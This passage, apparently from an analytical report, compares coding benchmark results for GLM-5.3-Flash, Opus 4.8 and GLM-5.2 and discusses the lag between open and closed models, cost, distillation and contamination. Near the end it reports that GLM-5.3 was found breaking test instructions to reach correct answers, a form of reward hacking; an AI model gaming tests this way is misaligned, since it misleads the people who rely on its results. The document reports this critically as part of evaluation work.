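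Version 4.1 followed in the autumn. In the team's numbering, a change in the first digit means that the agents have to run again, and a change in the second means that the old attempts are regraded with corrected tests. The model directory LLM Reference copies two Flash rows from the 4.1 leaderboard onto its page *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The row with effort "none" fell from 35.8% to 35.5%, a difference of one attempt. In the row with effort "max", Flash solved 37.0%, or 122 of 330 attempts. That is five more than in the "none" row, well within run-to-run variation, which fits the reading that the "none" attempts were actually run at "max".

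Regrading is unlikely to have brought Opus 4.8 level with Flash. That would have required about 40 of its failed attempts to become passes, and the same corrections changed the result of only one Flash attempt.

### Agents on Rails

Ruby on Rails is a widely used framework for building web applications. In *Agents on Rails*, published on the framework's website, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) introduced a benchmark of 21 tasks. All the tasks concern one application, Writebook, and each is written as a colleague would file it, as a bug report, a security finding or a request for a small feature. In one task, the agent must erase a user's account along the lines of European data protection law, but the instructions don't specify exactly how far the erasure should go.

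The agent runs in a small harness modelled on mini-swe-agent, with a command line as its only tool. Hidden tests then check how the application behaves. Every model gets three attempts at each task, under the same limits on steps and cost.

| | Attempts solved | Share | SE if all 63 attempts are independent | SE if only the 21 tasks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 52 of 63 | 82.5% | 4.8 | 8.3 |
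| Opus 4.8 | 50 of 63 | 79.4% | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 of 63 | 66.7% | 5.9 | 10.3 |

The last two columns differ because three attempts at one task are not three separate pieces of evidence. A model that misunderstands a bug once will often misunderstand it again. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, the standard error is

SE = √((p(1 − p)/63) × (1 + 2ρ)).

If the three attempts at each of the 21 tasks were independent (ρ = 0), the benchmark would amount to 63 independent trials, and if they always ended the same way (ρ = 1), it would amount to 21. The actual ρ lies between the two and is certainly above zero, because every run of every model in the first round of eight solved the same six tasks. GLM-5.2 was one of the eight, so all 21 of its failures came from the other 15 tasks.

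Flash leads Opus 4.8 by two attempts, or 3.2 points. The standard error of that difference is between 7.0 and 12.1 points, so the lead is within the noise. Flash leads GLM-5.2 by ten attempts, or 15.9 points, with a standard error between 7.6 and 13.2 points. That lead is 1.2 to 2.1 standard errors, which is only suggestive, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than this because the models ran the same tasks. Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to treat a score as 21 observations with about five points of noise.

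Kryukov and Petrov also ran Flash twice, first as the anonymous Ox Alpha preview and then, after the release, under its real name. They repeated all 63 attempts and report the same score of 52. Flash also finished two attempts ahead of the larger GLM-5.3, which beats it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified, so a two-attempt gap evidently doesn't mean much on this benchmark.

The effort levels in this test favour Flash over Opus 4.8, because every model ran at its maker's default, which was "max" for both GLM models and "high" for Opus 4.8. In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, higher effort raised the share of attempts solved from 73% at its default of "medium" to about 86% at "high" and 89% at the next level up. Opus 4.8 started from a higher level and had less room to improve, but a gain of only four points would have put it ahead of Flash. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is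 unaffected because both GLM models ran at "max".

A solution can also pass the tests for these tasks without using Rails well. Each task is built around one Rails feature that its description doesn't name. A good solution would use that feature, but the tests also accept custom code that replaces it, which developers would then have to maintain. In the first round, the models mostly wrote such replacements. Even Fable 5.1, which did best on this measure, used the right feature unprompted in only 41% of its runs.

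Flash's 63 attempts cost $3.31 in total, or about five cents each. Grok 4.6 solved 52, the same number as Flash, but cost about fifteen times as much.

### SWE-bench Verified

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has results for all three models on 500 real software bugs. The standard errors are much smaller than on the other coding tests because there are so many tasks. Vals AI used mini-swe-agent for every model in the table.

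| | Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 92.0% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 92% | 82% | 88% |
| 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| Tokens per task | 0.79 million | 1.54 million | 1.61 million |
| Time per task | 64 min | 11 min | 9 min |
| Cost per task | $0.02 | $0.71 | $1.92 |

The times in the first column are estimates of how long a fix would take a human engineer. The table omits three tasks rated at more than four hours.

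Flash failed 40 of the 500 tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 57. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the only informative ones are those that one model solved and the other didn't. If there are D of these, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √D. D can be at most 97, which would happen if the models never failed the same task, and √97 is about 10. The actual difference of 17 tasks is therefore at least 1.7 times what chance would typically produce. If Opus 4.8 also failed half of the tasks that Flash failed, D would be 57 and the ratio would be about 2.3.

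Judging only by the choice of tasks, Flash's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real. But the lead is only 3.4 points, and in tests by Bjarnason and his co-authors, repeated runs of one model on these bugs differed by up to 6 points. The settings also weaken the result, because Opus 4.8 presumably ran at "high" again. Vals AI keeps each maker's defaults, apart from raising the output limit.

None of this explains away Flash's 9.2-point lead over GLM-5.2. Flash solved 46 more tasks, at least four times the typical chance difference, and the lead is larger than any spread between runs that Bjarnason's team saw. Both models default to "max". Among the independent coding results, this is the best evidence that Flash is better than its larger predecessor.

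This benchmark is weaker evidence about new work. OpenAI published this selection of bugs in August 2024, and the fixes are in the public history of well-known projects, so all three models could have learned some of them. Vals AI stopped running the benchmark in September because the best models were close to the maximum, with Opus 5 at 97.0%. A high score also doesn't carry over reliably to other coding work. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second with 96.4% but scored only 54.7% in Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight points less than Flash.

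Flash took 64 minutes per task, almost seven times as long as Opus 4.8, though it used half as many tokens. The hosting service was probably the reason. Flash averaged about 12,000 tokens per minute here and about 63,000 in the same tester's Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs. These rates include input tokens, so they don't measure writing speed, and some tasks involve more waiting than others. Still, a fivefold difference suggests that speed depends heavily on the host and the day.

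Flash's cost of two cents also needs a caveat, because Vals AI probably benefited from the half-price offer. At list prices, 0.79 million tokens would cost at least 2.4 cents even if the host had charged all of them at the low rate for cached input, and output costs far more. Opus 4.8's cost also depends on the harness. In Claude Code it scored 85.8%, slightly less than in mini-swe-agent, but a task took a little over two minutes and cost $0.67 instead of $1.92. A company that already uses Claude Code would therefore save less by switching to Flash than the table implies.

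### FrontierCode, APEX-Agents and human votes

LLM Reference's page *GLM-5.3-Flash* also collects results that benchmark owners measured for Flash alone. These results help describe the model but can't show how it ranks against Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2.

Flash scored 31.8 on FrontierCode 1.1 at maximum effort. Cognition, which owns the benchmark, gave Flash five attempts at each of 100 tasks in a harness called chisel. The score is a composite, not the percentage of Flash's changes that a project's maintainers would accept. The choice of tasks alone gives the score a standard error of up to 4.7 points. It isn't comparable with scores on FrontierCode 2.0, the version in Artificial Analysis's current index.

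APEX-Agents 1.1, from the company Mercor, tests professional work with tools. An agent may take up to 100 steps and three hours. Flash completed 52.8% of its attempts, with a margin of ±5.3 points. Mercor counted 957 attempts. If all of them were independent, the 95% margin would be ±3.2 points. If they were three attempts at each of 319 tasks, and each task counted as one observation, it would be about ±5.5. Mercor's margin is close to the second figure, so it probably accounts for the choice of tasks, unlike Terminal-Bench's.

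Flash's average score on APEX-Agents, with credit for partial work, was 66.8. If a completed attempt earns 100, the failed ones must have averaged about 30:

(66.8 − 52.8)/(1 − 0.528) ≈ 30.

Most of Flash's failed attempts were therefore far from finished, and a user who took one over would usually still have most of the work to do.

The human votes reported here cover chat and images but not coding. On LMArena, visitors see two anonymous answers to their own question and pick the better one, and the site computes Elo-like ratings from the votes. In October, Flash ranked 35th on the text leaderboard with a rating of 1,476 from 38,359 votes, and the 95% interval was about five points either way. The ranking corrects statistically for style, such as length and formatting, which can strongly sway judges. But visitors voting on chat answers aren't checking whether a program runs, so the ranking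 is weak evidence of how well Flash works as a coding agent.

ARC Prize measured 65.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Epoch AI measured 90.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 17.1% on FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems.

### Where Flash leads, ties and trails

Five outside coding tests have results for both Flash and Opus 4.8. The DeepSWE figures are Datacurve's.

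| Test | Harness | Flash minus Opus 4.8 | Standard error | Flash minus GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Code | +12 | 6.0 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-swe-agent | +3.4 | 1.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | +4.4 | up to 6.5 | +19 |
| Agents on Rails | similar to mini-swe-agent | +3.2 | 7.0 to 12.1 | +15.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Vals AI) | Terminus 2 | −9.0 | up to 7.0 | −4.9 |

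Flash leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and probably has a small lead on SWE-bench Verified. It ties on DeepSWE and Agents on Rails. It trails on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by less than 1.5 standard errors.

Effort levels don't explain the pattern, because Opus 4.8 ran at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it lost by the most. Prior exposure to the tasks doesn't fit well either. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks had been public for nine months when Flash came out, much longer than the 4.0 tasks, yet Flash did worse on 2.1.

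The harness is a more likely explanation. Flash did well in Claude Code and in three tests built on mini-swe-agent or a similar harness. It fell behind both other models only in Terminus 2, which has a strict reply format. Opus 4.8 seems less sensitive to the harness. Its scores in Claude Code and Terminus 2 differ by only about two to four points, and Vals AI and the Terminal-Bench team disagree about which suits it better.

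Time limits could produce the same pattern. Flash had six to eight hours per task in its Claude Code runs, while Vals AI kept the much shorter limits of version 2.1. Because the harness and the time limit changed together, we can't separate their effects using these results. Running Flash on version 2.1 in Claude Code with the normal limits would resolve most of this uncertainty.

Flash's good results are the relevant ones for someone who already works in Claude Code. A company that builds its own agent software should test Flash there before replacing Opus 4.8, because Flash may score much lower in a harness that doesn't suit it.

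Task length may also matter. On SWE-bench Verified, Flash and Opus 4.8 were level on the quickest fixes, and Flash was nine points ahead on those that would take a person one to four hours. That group has only 42 tasks, so nine points is about one standard error, but Flash's large lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has long tasks, also suggests that it compares better on longer work. Zhipu's own NL2Repo result conflicts with this, because that benchmark also has long tasks and Flash was 13.4 points behind.

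The tasks' different starting points could explain why these results differ. In SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE and Agents on Rails, the agent starts with a working project that it can run and search for clues. In NL2Repo, it starts with an empty folder and has to design everything itself. None of the five outside tests focuses mainly on building a project from scratch, so Zhipu's figures are still the only evidence for the widest gap in Opus 4.8's favour.

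## What the results say about the gap between open and closed models

GLM-5.3-Flash matched Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index 90 days after Opus 4.8 came out, at about a twentieth of the cost per task. By then Anthropic had a better model, Claude Opus 5, which had come out on 24 July and led the same index with 63 points, six more than Flash. Much of the disagreement about open models comes from not separating how long they take to catch up, how far behind they are on a given day, and what equal performance costs.

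### How researchers compute the lag

Suppose that an open model's weights become public on day D and that the model scores S on some index. If T is the first day on which a publicly available closed model had a score of at least S, then

lag = D − T.

For Flash, D is 26 August and T is 28 May, which gives the 90 days. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this formula to the 23 open models that had each beaten every earlier open model. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March.

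Government testers mostly found longer lags for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking tasks.

| Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
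| Artificial Analysis's index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's mix of benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, long attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

Since all four rows concern the same model, the choice of tests alone can double the lag.

A tiny difference in score can have a similar effect. In the scores Epoch AI published in May, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 has 149.94 points and GPT-5 has 150.00. GPT-5 came out eight months before GLM-5.1, so the formula gives a lag of at least eight months. With a tenth of a point more, GLM-5.1 would have passed GPT-5 and been matched with a later model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which came out less than five months before GLM-5.1. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a tenth of a point is too small to show which model is better.

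Averages over several models are steadier. Epoch AI puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by roughly the same number of points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so a given gap in points doesn't always correspond to the same number of months.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

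All these figures compare public releases, but closed labs have their models for some time before releasing them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, puts the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4, and at 114 days for Fable 5 if its training ended in mid-February. The lag behind the labs' internal models is therefore months longer.

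### The best closed model on the same day

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 only 57 days apart. When an open model comes out 90 days after its target, a newer model will usually be in first place, as was the case for Flash. Flash trailed Opus 5 by six points, and the gap grew to nine (42 against 51) when Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of the index in September. Flash also trails on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored about 36%, while Opus 5 scored 49% in Artificial Analysis's runs.

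Flash was not the best open model either. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on the index on 1 September, and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader. On Epoch AI's index, the gap that day was five points, compared with an average gap of eight. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, adds that the gap resets with every release cycle.

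The closed models soon pulled away again. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.5 had scored 158 in April, so the top closed-model score rose about 16 points in less than seven months, twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

On 3 December, Raschka found these scores on the Progress Index:

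| Model | Access | Score | Days since a closed model first reached this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | open-weight | 323 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 31 points behind Fable 5.2, the closed leader, and 14 points ahead of Amazon Ergo, the best American open model. The two gaps are about equal in days, but the gap to Fable is more than twice as large in points because Anthropic's last improvement was large. The 93-day figure measures how long ago Kimi's level was first reached. It doesn't predict how long open models will need to reach 368.

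### Is the gap narrowing?

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that it is. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the history of language models, so they divide that history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work) and use tests from each era. Within an era, they set the best score on each test to 100 and average the results. They measure how long open models took to catch up with the era's first closed model.

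In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with closed ones, measured from OpenAI's o1-preview to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Other measurements also suggest that the gap is narrowing. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind GPT-5.5 in April. A year earlier, they were 13 points behind the leader, and both scored much lower. On hacking tasks, UK AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

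Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. By Mozilla's estimate, this length is 1.74 times greater for closed models and doubles every 5.5 months. Their lead in time is then

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

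Such extrapolations have a poor record. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the hosting company Doubleword, predicted in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

The halving rule is based on three eras, which give only two ratios to compare. It also depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. If GPT-5.2 is counted as the first model of the agentic era, the time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The rule also measures the time taken to catch up with a particular closed model, which closed labs may have replaced several times since. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed lab moves ahead at the start of each era and the others then copy its advances.

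Open models are closer to closed models than they were at the end of 2024, when DeepSeek V3 trailed by almost ten months. Since then, the lag on general indexes has mostly moved between two and six months, without a steady decline. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's figures are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

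### Do private and newer tests show a wider gap?

*How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose data is not publicly accessible. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. In this analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out.

US government tests fit this view. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis's index to calculate a gap of 2.2 months for the same model. CAISI published scores by benchmark for GLM-5.2.

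| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | private | 41.7 | 60.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| FrontierScience | public | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | public | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | public | 98.6 | 97.1 |

In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI built the benchmark and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained on it. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points, about three standard errors. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI replied that it was significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

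Bad hosting is an unlikely explanation. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with Zhipu's recommended settings, and first checked that it could reproduce two of Zhipu's published scores. But something in its set-up may still have hurt GLM-5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score is 7.5 points below Vals AI's for GLM-5.2 but only 1.5 points below for Opus 4.8. Part of the PortBench gap could have the same cause.

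The table also shows that the size of the gap depends on more than whether a benchmark is private. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics of OTIS-AIME, both models score so close to the maximum that there is little room for a gap. SWE-bench Verified is public and old, yet the gap there is almost 12 points. In April, Artificial Analysis likewise found the widest gaps on hard tests. The three leading open models scored 4% to 12% on CritPt's physics problems, against 27% for GPT-5.5.

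Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which contradicts the simple version of this argument, that open models do well only on easy, familiar tests. Someone who believes in the wider gap can reply that most of the tasks were public before Flash came out. GLM-5.2 came out before the tasks did, and it scored far below Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

Both results fit a more careful version of the claim, that the gap is widest when a new test first appears and the next generation of open models closes much of it. They don't show whether developers improved the skill being tested or trained their models for the test. Running Flash on PortBench would show whether its improvement over GLM-5.2 carries over to tasks that Zhipu has never seen.

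Results on hacking tasks suggest that the newer open models have gained real skill but are further behind closed models than the general indexes imply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average and Kimi K3 to step 17, while the best American models got to step 28.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 then became the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, 6 to 7 months behind closed models.

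Anthropic's researchers give a similar figure in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Both models can build working attacks on software without human help. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but it has little reason to exaggerate how quickly Zhipu caught up.

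### When the price matters more

A company that can already do its work with an open model may not care which model leads the index. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable and $4.40 with GLM-5.2. DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, told the magazine that DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi and gets better quality for less money. In one week that month, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms used through OpenRouter.

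Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that the cost of a task falls enormously once an open model can do it. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to spread mainly in repetitive automation and says the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

Whether a cheap model saves money depends on what failures cost. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs r and the model succeeds with probability p, then the average cost of one success, with retries, is

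(c + r)/p.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and solves 36% of tasks, and an expensive one costs $10 and solves 49%. The success rates are those of Flash and Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the costs are invented. If automatic tests check the work for free, each success costs $1.39 with the cheap model and $20.41 with the expensive one. If an engineer has to check each attempt, the cheap model's advantage shrinks, and it disappears when each check costs about $26, or about 16 minutes of the engineer's time at $100 an hour.

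The formula favors the cheap model because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. On DeepSWE, Flash failed some tasks on every attempt, so retrying would not help a user who needs one of those tasks done.

The OpenRouter figure is also a weak guide to spending, because it counts tokens. If the other 43% of tokens cost ten times as much per token, the Chinese models would have received only about 12% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

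Not all strong open models are as cheap as Flash. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, and Mozilla found that the best open model in September cost 60% as much as the closed leader. Even people who measure the narrowing gap don't always switch to open models. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work, and partly to Anthropic's better products.

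### Why the GLM models score so well

Of the possible explanations for a high score, contamination is the simplest but has the least direct evidence here. Flash kept most of its lead over GLM-5.2 when Artificial Analysis moved to more private tests, where memorised answers would not have helped.

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark is harder to detect, because the model never sees the real questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can raise their scores on public tests by building many practice environments that closely imitate them. Zhipu's automated system for building environments could do this, though there is no public evidence that it copied particular benchmarks. GLM-5.2's near ties on several public tests and large deficit on PortBench fit this explanation. Flash's results fit it less well, because Flash also did well on Agents on Rails, a little-known benchmark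 from September.

This kind of training can also encourage reward hacking, which Zhipu had already seen in GLM-5.2. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke some tests' instructions to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A benchmark that checks only the final result would count these answers as successes. The finding concerns GLM-5.3 in security tests, so it doesn't prove that Flash cheats, but it is a reason to check Flash's attempts for the same behaviour.

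A third possibility is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government has accused Zhipu of doing this on a large scale. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named Zhipu, as Z.AI, along with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the accusation is that Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

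That is little compared with the 30 trillion tokens in Flash's training data, but a lot for post-training. Flash generates about 133,000 tokens for an average task on Artificial Analysis's current index, so a billion tokens would cover about 7,500 worked examples of that length. GPT-5.5 came out less than two months before the weights of GLM-5.2. Outputs from GPT-5.5 could have influenced the last stages of GLM-5.2's training, and there was more time to use them for GLM-5.3 and Flash.

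Flash's scores would still be valid if Zhipu used distillation, because a model that learned to fix a bug from Claude can still fix the bug. But the short lag would then depend partly on access to American models. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they get, and if that works, the lag could grow. Still, copying Opus 4.8 can't easily explain how Flash beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Zhipu must have added something, whether from another company's model or from its own reinforcement learning.

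Some of the progress certainly comes from Zhipu's own engineering. GLM-5.2 reuses the results of its attention indexer across every four layers, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 at the maximum input length, according to Tech Buzz China Insider. Zhipu also trained the model on long agent runs that filled its million-token context window. Reducing the computation for attention lets a company with limited computing power train on much longer tasks. Flash beat GLM-5.2 on most tests with less than half as many active parameters. Distillation may have helped a small model reach those scores, but copied answers and leaked test questions can't reduce the computation a model needs for each token.
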